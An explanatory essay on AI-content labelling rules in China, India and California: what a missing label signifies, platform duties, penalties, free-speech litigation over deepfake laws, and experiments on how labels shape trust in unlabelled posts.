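Article 6 is a legal rule for interpreting a missing mark. Under the 1909 US Copyright Act, a work without a notice was usually free to copy. Under Article 6, a platform that finds no metadata must look for the next kind of evidence, and the wording that viewers see depends on which kind it finds.

Suppose someone screenshots a labelled AI picture and posts it without declaring that it came from AI. The screenshot loses the metadata but keeps the visible label. The platform must tell viewers that it suspects the picture is AI-generated. That wording is probably too cautious for most screenshots, but people can also paste a false label onto a real photograph.

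It is also odd that a user's own declaration supports only "might be". Most people have little reason to claim falsely that they used AI, but someone could repost an embarrassing real video of a politician and declare it AI-generated to discredit it. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that police in Yangzhou acted against a man who had falsely claimed that a company's real video of a car drifting was AI-generated.

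The second and third checks could make a missing label much more informative. In the earlier example, AI made 300 of 1,000 items. Suppose 180 of the 300 still have their metadata when they reach the platform. Of the other 120, users declare 30, and the platform's software detects half of the remaining 90. The software also wrongly flags 14 of the 700 human works, or 2%. An unlabelled item would have about a 15% chance of being AI-made if the platform checked only metadata, and about a 6% chance after all three checks.

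These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the software's accuracy. Of the 59 items labelled "suspected" in this example, about a quarter are human works. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of human works instead of 2%, most of the suspicions would be wrong. The cautious wording then helps, because the platform can pass on a doubtful result without presenting it as fact.

When a platform adds any of the three notices, it must also write its own name or code and a reference number into the file's metadata. The platform therefore repairs the missing mark, whereas under the 1976 US Copyright Act the copyright owner had to do it. If another user downloads the file and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may find a record that the original upload lacked. Content labeled as suspected AI on the first platform shouldn't be labeled as confirmed on the next, because a platform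 can use the firm wording only if the metadata makes clear that the content is AI-generated.

If the platform carried out these checks, a post with no notice has passed them. The Measures do not require the platform to vouch that the content is authentic.

### Unlabelled output and the ban on removal

A user can ask an AI company for output without the explicit label, as a film studio might if it doesn't want one in the middle of a scene. The company may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and it must keep records for at least six months. The CAC's Chinese text specifies that these records include who received the content, but the English translation omits this. The exception covers only the explicit label, so the studio's clip should still contain the metadata. A platform that receives the clip should detect the metadata and tell viewers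 that the clip is AI-generated.

Anyone who publishes AI content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Unlike the European labelling duty, this one has no exception for personal use.

Article 10 also forbids any person or organisation to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. They must not harm others' rights through improper labelling either, which could cover a competitor who puts an AI label on a company's real product video. Unlike the US ban on removing copyright information, the Chinese ban on removing labels does not require a connection to copyright infringement. It does require malice, so a person who loses the metadata by taking an ordinary screenshot has probably not broken it.

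The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 13 leaves penalties to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, which act under other laws. So, unlike in the EU, a company can't look up a single maximum penalty for a missing label.

### What India requires

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They apply to intermediaries, which are services, such as social networks, that store or pass on information for other people.

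The rules cover "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images or video created or altered by computer that show a person or event in a way people are likely to take for real. A cartoon dragon would not count. Plain text would not count either, although the junior minister Jitin Prasada named synthetic text among the threats when he described the rules to Parliament, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes* (2026).

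The definition excludes three kinds of work:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction and noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning
- ordinary documents, presentations, and teaching or research materials, unless the result is a false document or record
- changes made only to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the content

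There is no exclusion for satire or art, for which the EU has a lighter labelling rule.

An intermediary whose service can be used to make or share synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures to block any that is unlawful, including sexual images of people who did not consent and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. This duty applies even if the content is labelled. All other synthetic content needs a prominent label or, for audio, a spoken disclosure at the start.

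Permitted content must also carry permanent metadata or a similar record, as far as technically feasible, with an identifier for the service that made it. The intermediary may not enable anyone to remove or suppress the label or the metadata. Read literally, this could prohibit an app from offering an ordinary cropping tool. India's ban applies to the intermediary, while China's applies to everyone.

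MeitY's draft of October 2025 required a label to fill at least 10% of the visual area, which in a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel video is equivalent to a band 108 pixels high across the whole picture. The final rules require only a "prominent" label that people can easily notice. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports that observers saw this as leaving room for technical and creative differences. Compliance is also harder to judge than it would be with a fixed size, since people may disagree about what is prominent. But a fixed size could have led to the kind of technical breach that was common under the 1909 Copyright Act, because a publisher would have been at fault if its readable label filled only 9% of the picture.

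### When an Indian platform loses its safe harbour

Large social networks must also ask the user, before a post appears, whether it is synthetic, and must use suitable technical measures to check the answer. If the user's declaration or the check "confirms" that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it clearly.

India's rule has no equivalent of China's "suspected" label. Suppose a platform's software estimates a 60% chance that a video is AI-made, but the user has declared that it is real. A Chinese platform could label the video as suspected AI. An Indian platform would have to decide whether 60% counts as confirmation, and the rules set no threshold. If the user instead admits using AI, the Indian platform must state that the video is synthetic, while a Chinese platform that finds no metadata states only that it might be.

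An Indian platform can lose its safe harbour over a missing label. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects only intermediaries that exercise due diligence. Under the 2026 rules, a platform has not exercised due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that broke the rules. In July 2026, the government told Parliament that intermediaries that do not comply lose the protection, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

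A platform should therefore not be in breach just because its software missed one unlabelled video, since it did not know about the video. But under an explanation attached to the rule, the platform's responsibility extends to taking "reasonable and proportionate technical measures" to verify declarations "and to ensure" that no synthetic content appears without a declaration or label. The phrase "reasonable and proportionate" more naturally applies to both tasks. On a stricter reading, the platform has to guarantee the result, so every missed video is a breach. The word "knowingly" in the main rule supports the more lenient reading.

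A platform that loses the safe harbour is liable only if someone has a legal claim over the content or the content is criminal. An unlabelled fake of a businesswoman taking a bribe could lead to a defamation suit, but an unlabelled fake of a sunset would create no liability. The penalty therefore rises with the harm, unlike a fixed fine. However, platforms also have little reason to label harmless content, which makes a missing label less informative.

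The amendment does not specify whether a platform that mishandles one video loses protection for that video or for everything it hosts. The difference could be enormous for a network with millions of posts a day.

The rules also leave unclear which AI companies they cover. The government told Parliament that whether a chatbot or image generator counts as an intermediary depends on what the service does. If it doesn't count, these labelling duties don't apply to it, and the platform that receives its output has to do more of the labelling work.

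### One fake crash in two countries

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to make a video of a well-known electric car bursting into flames. He records it from his screen, so the copy lacks the original's metadata, and crops out the visible label. Then he uploads the copy without declaring that AI made it.

In China, he has broken the duty to declare and almost certainly the ban on removing labels. The platform finds no metadata and no declaration. If its software detects traces of AI, the platform must add a "suspected" notice and record its finding in the new file's metadata. If the software detects nothing, viewers see the video without a label, and the platform has probably still met its duty because it carried out the checks.

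The police may act regardless of what the platform found. In August 2026 they publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses. In one, a man in Shangqiu used AI to fake a car crash and posted it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Xinhua reports that most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges. The police objected to the damage to the companies' reputations, so these cases don't show what penalty someone would face for a missing label alone.

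In India, if the AI tool's maker counts as an intermediary, the tool should have refused to make the video, because the video shows a false event in a way likely to deceive. If the tool made it anyway and the man tells the platform that it is real, the platform has to check. If the platform's software confirms that AI made the video, a label is unlikely to be enough, because the platform is supposed to block such deceptive content.

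If the software misses the video, the platform publishes it without a label and probably keeps its safe harbour for now. A court or an authorised official can then order the platform to remove the video, and it has three hours to comply, down from 36. If the platform learns that the video is fake and leaves it up, it has failed in its due diligence. The carmaker could then sue the platform as well as the man, though it would still have to prove its case.

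If the clip also impersonated the carmaker's chief executive, the platform would have a shorter deadline. Platforms have two hours to act on impersonation complaints, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, an Indian guide to the rules. They may also have to reveal the user's identity to the victim where the law requires it.

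### Enforcement in China

Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on 2 September that Chinese authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These figures cover the second phase of a campaign that began in April. In the first phase, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, according to Hong Kong China News Agency (2026).

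The figures are a poor measure of whether people label AI content, because the campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. Xinhua's longer Chinese report (2026) lists accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with sensational plots. The authorities objected to the plots, and nothing in the report suggests a label would have helped.

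A more relevant figure is the 13,421 accounts that the authorities dealt with in a separate crackdown on false information without AI labels, according to a headline from Hong Kong China News Agency. But those posts were false as well as unlabelled. The clearest examples of action over labels themselves involve two ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned both for labelling violations. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling requirements.

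The regulator has reported that ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and other chatbots are complying better with the labelling rules. It did not say what share of their output carries labels.

The Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan has defended the Measures as a way to limit false and harmful information as far as possible without spoiling the user's experience, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Letting users request unlabelled output fits that aim. But the platforms that check for labels also enforce China's much broader controls on speech, and labelling content does not protect it from those controls.

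### Objections to the Indian rules

Platforms in India had only ten days between the rules' publication and their start date to set up labelling, metadata and much faster removal. Large platforms also had to collect and check users' declarations. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes the new obligations as significant. The cost is likely to be hardest on small platforms, as Singh points out, even though they don't have to collect or check declarations.

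Free-speech advocates object mainly to the three-hour deadline. *The 3-Hour Countdown* (Bordoloi, 2026) described a "firestorm" over it on the day the rules took effect. Singh reports that critics fear platforms will rely on automated systems and remove lawful satire, parody and political commentary. A user has almost no chance to challenge an order before the post disappears. These are serious objections to fast removal, but they are weaker objections to the labels, which leave the post visible.

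Officials reply that 36 hours was too slow once a fake had gone viral. Prasada told Parliament that labels and traceable metadata help users recognise synthetic content and prevent deception. The government has also introduced detection tools called Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). The speed at which fakes spread is a reason for a shorter deadline, but it doesn't show how a platform can recognise satire in three hours.

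By December 2026 the rules had been in force for just over nine months, and no reported case appears to have settled when a platform loses its safe harbour over a missing label. Platforms may become cautious long before a court decides. Under the rules, removing content to comply, even with automated tools, does not endanger the safe harbour, but they contain no similar provision for labels added by mistake. A platform that can't tell whether a political clip is real may therefore find it safer to delete the clip than to label it.

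## California: a compulsory hidden mark, an optional visible label and free-speech limits

The California AI Transparency Act requires companies that offer AI generators to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio their systems make. For its first two months, it also required them to offer users an optional visible label. California dropped that requirement on 30 September 2026.

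State senator Josh Becker's original act, SB 942, passed in 2024 and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved that date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duties, and added duties for platforms and camera makers that start later. Becker's second bill, SB 1000, rewrote much of the act and took effect as soon as the governor signed it. CalMatters (2026) has published the current text.

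| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Companies whose generators have over a million monthly users must mark the output, offer a visible label and provide a tool that reads the mark |
| 30 September 2026 | Companies of any size must mark the output and provide the tool, but need not offer a visible label |
| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms must show users the marks they find, and sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer ones that leave no mark |
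| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras and phones must have them mark photographs and recordings by default |
| 1 January 2029 | The act extends to AI designed mainly to assist people with disabilities |

### The hidden mark

The mark must give the company's name, the name and version of the system, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. It does not have to show who used the system.

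The mark must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the act does not name C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata. If someone strips C2PA metadata from a file, a watermark or digital fingerprint can help software find a copy of that metadata stored elsewhere.

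Each company must provide a free tool that checks whether its own system created or altered a file, or send users to another organisation's tool. The act does not require a single tool that checks for every company's marks.

The marking duty does not cover text, or minor changes such as cropping and colour correction. It also exempts services that provide only video games without user-made content. The original act exempted similar television, streaming and film services, but SB 1000 removed that exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

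Many companies build products on a model they license from a provider, and a licensee could switch off the marking. Under the original act, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning of this. It now has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to send a warning. A warned licensee has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and must report which it did. If it fails to do so, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general. The licensee has four days to repair the problem, whereas the 1976 US Copyright Act gave owners five years to register. But the provider doesn't have to check what its licensees do, so a licensee that disables the mark may go unnoticed.

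Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, warned that some people who cannot speak use an AI voice, and that marking it as AI-generated could misrepresent their own words as synthetic or reveal their disability. The legislature exempted assistive systems until 2029. After that, the mark must state whether the system is mainly assistive. This addresses the first concern better than the second, because a mark that identifies an assistive voice may also reveal the speaker's disability.

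### The label users could decline

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required a covered company to offer users a visible label that identified content as AI-generated and was clear, conspicuous and hard to remove. Users could decline the label without breaking any rule in the act, so a missing label had no legal effect. California gave them no reward for accepting it, whereas a copyright notice earns a small advantage in court. A missing label was also poor evidence of forgery, because honest users could decline it too.

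Becker gave a related reason for dropping the label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes his warning that visible labels create "a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic" and that labelled content is suspect. Researchers call it the implied authenticity effect when labels make people more likely to believe unlabelled content. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are still the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. TechNet, a technology industry group, welcomed the change and called compulsory visible labelling unfeasible.

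Becker's argument is strong against an optional label that few people accept, but weaker against a compulsory label that nearly everyone attaches, because viewers would then have good reason to trust unlabelled pictures more.

SB 1000 also ended any suits already filed over conduct that the new version allows. If a city had sued a company in August for not offering the visible label, it could not have continued the case in October. When Congress made copyright notices optional, by contrast, it kept the old rules for copies distributed before the change.

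### Platforms from 2027 and cameras from 2028

From January 2027, large platforms must check what users post for marks. The rule covers social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. A platform must clearly show whether content has a mark and which AI system or camera it came from, and must let users inspect the details. It can ignore marks that do not follow widely adopted standards. The current wording of the rule is in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026).

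Platforms could therefore show viewers that AI made a picture, which would bring back Becker's dropped label in another form. But unlike a Chinese platform, a Californian one does not have to look for other traces of AI or ask users to declare its use. If somebody removes the mark before uploading a picture, the platform can show it without any warning.

Platforms also may not knowingly strip these marks, to the extent technically feasible. The ban does not require intent to deceive or a link to copyright infringement, so it avoids the main difficulties of proof under section 1202. But it covers only large platforms, so an individual who strips the mark does not violate the act.

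The camera rule could change what a missing mark means. Camera makers must offer users a mark that records the maker's name, the device, the time and the date, and new devices must add it by default. The Assembly committee describes California's plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real" and displaying both labels online.

Suppose again that AI made 300 of 1,000 items, and that 240 of them still have their marks when they reach a platform. If none of the 700 human-made items have camera marks, 60 of the 760 unmarked items are AI-made, or about 8%. If half of the human-made items have camera marks, only 410 items are unmarked and the share rises to about 15%. If 90% have them, it rises to 46%. As cameras mark more real photographs, viewers have more reason to suspect a picture with no mark.

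This would be unfair to people with old phones, and to photographers who turn off the mark for privacy. The marks can also mislead. The committee notes that someone can pass a real picture through an AI system and get back a picture that looks the same but has an AI watermark. Conversely, someone can display an AI picture on a screen and photograph it with a camera that adds its own mark, so the AI picture carries a camera's mark.

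For now, as in the EU, one unmarked image does not show that a company broke the law. An enforcer would need to test the generator to see whether it marks its output.

### A penalty of $5,000 a day

A company that breaks the act owes $5,000 per violation, and each day is a separate violation. Only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty, so a viewer deceived by an unmarked fake cannot collect it. Under a provision that expires in 2029, a company that falsely describes its system as assistive technology owes $50,000 a day.

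A generator that left no marks for a year would cost its owner about $1.8 million. The act does not specify whether every unmarked picture also counts as a violation. For a company making a million pictures a day, that could be the difference between $5,000 and $5 billion a day. A court would probably count only days, because counting pictures would make the daily rule almost redundant. In 1889, an American court similarly refused to multiply the penalty for 10,000 false copyright notices by the number of copies.

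When counted by the day, the Californian penalty is harder on small companies than on large ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces a European fine of at most €60,000, and the Californian penalty would exceed that in about two weeks. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a full year of Californian penalties would be about 0.02% of turnover. SB 1000 made this imbalance matter more by extending the act to small companies.

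### When the government can compel a label

California could have tried to make the visible label compulsory for users. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. When a law targets speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that a less restrictive law would not work, and most laws fail this test.

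The test is much easier to pass when a law requires a business to disclose facts about what it sells. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

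The Court limited that test in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was controversial.

It also ruled against a requirement that unlicensed centres disclose that they had no licence, even though this was a plain fact about the centres themselves. California had shown only a hypothetical problem, and the notice, in as many as 13 languages, could drown out a centre's own advertisement. A factually accurate AI label could also fail if it were too large or the state had too little evidence of harm.

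### Satire and the election deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and in September signed new laws on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* that he sued minutes later.

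One of the laws, AB 2839, banned deceptive AI-made or altered political advertisements in the 120 days before an election unless they were labelled "manipulated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Kohls's lawyers said the law also covered other election messages, including satire, and that the required label was too big to fit on his videos.

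Federal judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law on 2 October 2024. He called most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", Fortune (2024) reported. On 29 August 2025 he ruled it unconstitutional, finding that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny and concluded that California had chosen censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and replies from other speakers.

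California argued that the law only required a disclaimer. Mendez answered that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" and was an undue burden for that reason alone. His argument is less convincing for Kohls's own video, which Kohls had already labelled as parody. But Kohls had chosen the wording and size himself, and a large official warning could well ruin a short comic clip.

The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez ruled against it in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal safe harbour for platforms (The Washington Times, 2025). California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed a brief defending the ruling in March 2026. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

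These decisions leave room for narrower duties on speakers. A third law, AB 2355, requires political campaigns to disclose AI in their advertisements, and when the Assembly committee listed the blocked laws in June 2026, it did not include this one. Campaigns already have to state who paid for an advertisement, so adding a line about AI burdens them less than it would a comedian.

In September 2026 Newsom also signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. The advertising industry had argued that the law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). California is more likely to get the lenient test for this law than it was with Kohls, because an advertiser is selling something and the disclosure is about its own advertisement.

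### Duties on AI companies

The AI Transparency Act imposes duties on companies and does not restrict what their users say. The closest test so far concerns AB 2013, another California law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

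xAI appealed, and Lawfare expects that the appeal may address how courts should judge compulsory disclosures by AI companies. A brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) urges the appeals court to treat the summaries as commercial speech and apply the lenient test from Zauderer. If the court agrees, the decision would help California defend the hidden mark, which also gives facts about a company's product. The two duties aren't identical, since a training summary appears on the company's own website and the mark goes into a picture that a user may publish as political speech.

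Companies may prefer to oppose state AI rules through politics. While Newsom was considering the September bills, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But the hidden mark has not been their main target. SB 1000 had no registered opponents when it came before the Assembly committee in June, and TechNet offered to support it if the legislature made some changes.

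The hidden mark also avoids most of Mendez's objection to disclaimers, because people can watch a satirical video without seeing the mark. From January 2027, a large platform may have to tell viewers that the same video is AI-made. The state would then be compelling the platform to speak, and the platform could cite NIFLA to argue that the message is about a user's video rather than its own service. California could reply that the message is a short factual statement already in the file, and that nobody has to change the video.

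## What people infer from a missing AI label, and how often labels are missing

When Becker proposed dropping California's visible label, he warned that labels lead people to trust whatever has none. Several experiments have tested this, mostly with pictures in mock social media posts. They fill a gap in Blaisdell's survey of copyright notices, which did not cover what people did when they found no notice. Other researchers have measured how often AI content on real platforms is labeled, so we can work out how much people should infer from a missing label.

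### When nothing has a label

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read short messages about public policy written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants were told nothing about the author, and most of them did not assume it was human. In this group, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

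*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that without labels, people tended to credit the art they liked to humans, whatever its source. The AI pictures had no obvious defects, so viewers had few other clues. The study could not establish whether people liked a picture more because they thought a person made it, or thought a person made it because they liked it.

### From fact-checks to AI labels

The worry about partial labelling comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some fake news headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. They called this the implied truth effect. One explanation is that readers assumed the headlines without warnings had passed a check. In the first experiment, belief in the headlines with warnings fell by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and belief in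 those without rose by 0.011, about a third as much.

Pennycook's team also tried labeling some headlines "Verified", and this removed the effect. Readers could then see that an unlabeled headline had not passed a check. California's plan to have cameras mark real photographs might work similarly.

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* suggested that AI labels might produce an "implied un-manipulated effect", which is another name for the implied authenticity effect. The analogy with fact-checks is imperfect, because AI labels indicate where content came from, not whether it is true.

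### Pictures with and without labels

A label reduces belief in the picture that carries it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans real examples of misleading AI pictures in late 2023. Across several wordings, labels reduced belief in the claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and effects of this size are small to moderate. The plain label "AI-Generated" reduced belief by only 0.14 in the first experiment, and labels like it had little effect on whether people said they would share the post. Each person saw only one post, so the experiments could not measure how labels affect the posts around them.

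*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested what people infer from a missing label. In April 2025, the researchers showed 877 German Instagram users twelve imitation Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained pictures that AI had made or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A third of the participants saw no labels. The others saw a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

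Both labels lowered the rating of an AI picture by about 0.09, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also raised the ratings of unlabelled pictures by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. This implied authenticity effect was about a fifth as large as the labels' direct effect.

The unlabelled pictures included both real photographs and AI pictures. Trust ratings rose by 0.024 for the real photographs, which is a benefit, and by 0.011 for the AI pictures, which is a harm, though the second rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that they had too few participants to be confident about the difference between the two rises.

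Some extra trust was also justified. Half of all the pictures involved AI, and half of those had labels, so AI was involved in only a third of the unlabelled ones. A participant who knew only these proportions should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was real from 50% to 67%. The ratings rose by about two points out of a hundred. This comparison is rough, because participants did not know the proportions and could examine the pictures, but it gives no sign that a missing label made them too trusting.

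The results also suggest how much labelling is needed to do more good than harm. Suppose a label always cuts belief in a fake by 0.091, and seeing labels always raises belief in an unlabelled fake by 0.019. Labelling more than about 17% of fakes would then reduce belief in fakes on average. If the true rise is 0.011, the threshold is about 11%. This is an argument against Becker's conclusion, at least for labels that reach a fair share of fakes. But the calculation treats all fakes as equally harmful, and the most harmful ones may be the least likely to have labels. The effect on unlabelled pictures might also grow if people came to expect a label on everything made with AI.

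The participants were not typical of the public either. Their average age was 31, only four were 65 or older, and they rated their own internet skills highly. Older people with less experience online might react differently to a missing label.

The evidence is mixed, and larger experiments on American-style political posts would help. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labelling only some of the content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less inclined to believe or share posts with AI pictures, even when their claims were true.

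Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found less support for the effect in *It Works When It Works*. When people saw unlabelled AI pictures after labelled ones, their belief that a human had made the unlabelled pictures hardly changed on average. The researchers attribute this to two effects that cancelled out: the missing label made a picture seem more authentic, while the earlier labels had made people more suspicious of pictures in general.

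These experiments make it likely that partial labelling gives some unlabelled content a small boost. The evidence that it helps fakes in particular is weaker. Becker was right about the direction of the effect, but the measured effect is too small to be a strong reason for giving up labels.

### True and false claims

A missing label can mislead people even when every AI picture is labeled. Someone can, for instance, post a photograph of a real flood with the wrong year and country in the caption. The photograph needs no AI label, because no AI was involved, but the post is still false.

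Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people from the US and the EU. Each participant judged 24 posts, made up of six of each of these kinds:

- a human-made picture with a true claim
- a human-made picture with a false claim, such as the discovery of an unknown species in Chernobyl
- an AI picture with a true claim, such as Lady Gaga's forthcoming appearance in the series *Wednesday*
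- an AI picture with a false claim, such as a migrant mob storming a hospital in Birmingham

A control group saw no labels. Another group saw labels on all the AI pictures and none of the human-made ones. For the last group, the researchers mislabelled two of the six pictures for each kind of post. They told everyone who saw labels that the platform used a system to label pictures that AI might have generated.

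Half of the posts with AI pictures were true, as were half of the posts with human-made ones, so a correct label gave no information about whether a claim was true. Participants still used it as a clue. Those who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI pictures, but less willing to believe true claims with AI pictures and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Their judgement of true claims with human-made pictures did not change significantly.

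Labels modestly improved how often participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures, which was 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. Across all posts, people who saw labels were slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones, though this difference was only just statistically significant.

The increased belief in false claims with human-made pictures is good evidence that labels affect how people judge the posts around them. Most of those pictures had no label in any group, so the labels on other posts probably caused the change. The results for unlabelled AI pictures are harder to interpret. The group that saw labelling mistakes believed false claims with AI pictures more often than the group that saw correct labels. But two of that group's six pictures lacked the warning that the other group received, and this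 alone could explain the difference.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that earlier research on AI-labelled headlines found no such spillover, and suggest that pictures may affect people differently from text. Participants may also have thought the system was checking facts, since their task was to identify false claims. A label that explained what it did not cover might reduce this mistake, but this experiment did not include one.

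People also trusted the labelling system less than their answers about the posts suggest. In the group with perfect labelling, 67% said they had noticed AI pictures without labels, although there were none. The question may have prompted some of them to say so. About three quarters of the people who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

### Labels on text

A missing label matters less if the label would have had little effect, and this may often be true of text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report.

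The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in learning more about the policy. But people who saw the label were about as likely to support the policy as those who didn't, and no more worried about misinformation online.

In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labels did not change how accurate people thought the messages were. The messages raised support for the policies by almost 10 points out of 100, and this rise differed by only 0.1 points between people who knew that AI had written the message and people who saw no label. The margin of error ran from about 1.7 points less persuasion to 2 points more, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a loss of up to a fifth of the messages' persuasive power.

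The wording of the labels may explain why the two teams got different results for accuracy. Gallegos's label credited "an expert AI model", which may have reassured people, while Wang's named ChatGPT. The choice of participants may also explain the difference, because the British participants were a random sample of the public, whereas the Americans had signed up to take online surveys.

Both teams ran their experiments in mid-2024, when many people knew little about generative AI. Wang's team first gave half of its participants a short explanation of the technology, and the label lowered that group's ratings of the article's accuracy by less. If familiarity has the same effect outside an experiment, labels on text may matter less today than they did in 2024.

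According to the news site The Debrief, a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* found that AI labels sometimes made false science posts more credible and accurate ones less credible. This contradicts the usual finding for pictures and is another reason not to assume that people gain by omitting a label.

### How often AI content has a label

Before 2026, at most about half of the AI content that researchers checked on social media had labels. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics examined the top search results for common hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. About a quarter of the posts contained AI content. Only around half of that content had a label on TikTok, and less than a quarter did on Instagram, even counting AI hashtags in captions as labels. The people who posted the content had added most of the labels.

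For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) carried out a broader audit at the end of August 2026. They collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 by hand. Of these, 400 came from searches for words connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and 100 came from searches for terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai".

The researchers used the European Commission's guidelines to identify 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts on risky topics. Only 14 (33%) had an AI label. Across the whole sample, deepfakes with a known view count had a median of 160,000 views, so unlabelled fakes were not limited to obscure accounts.

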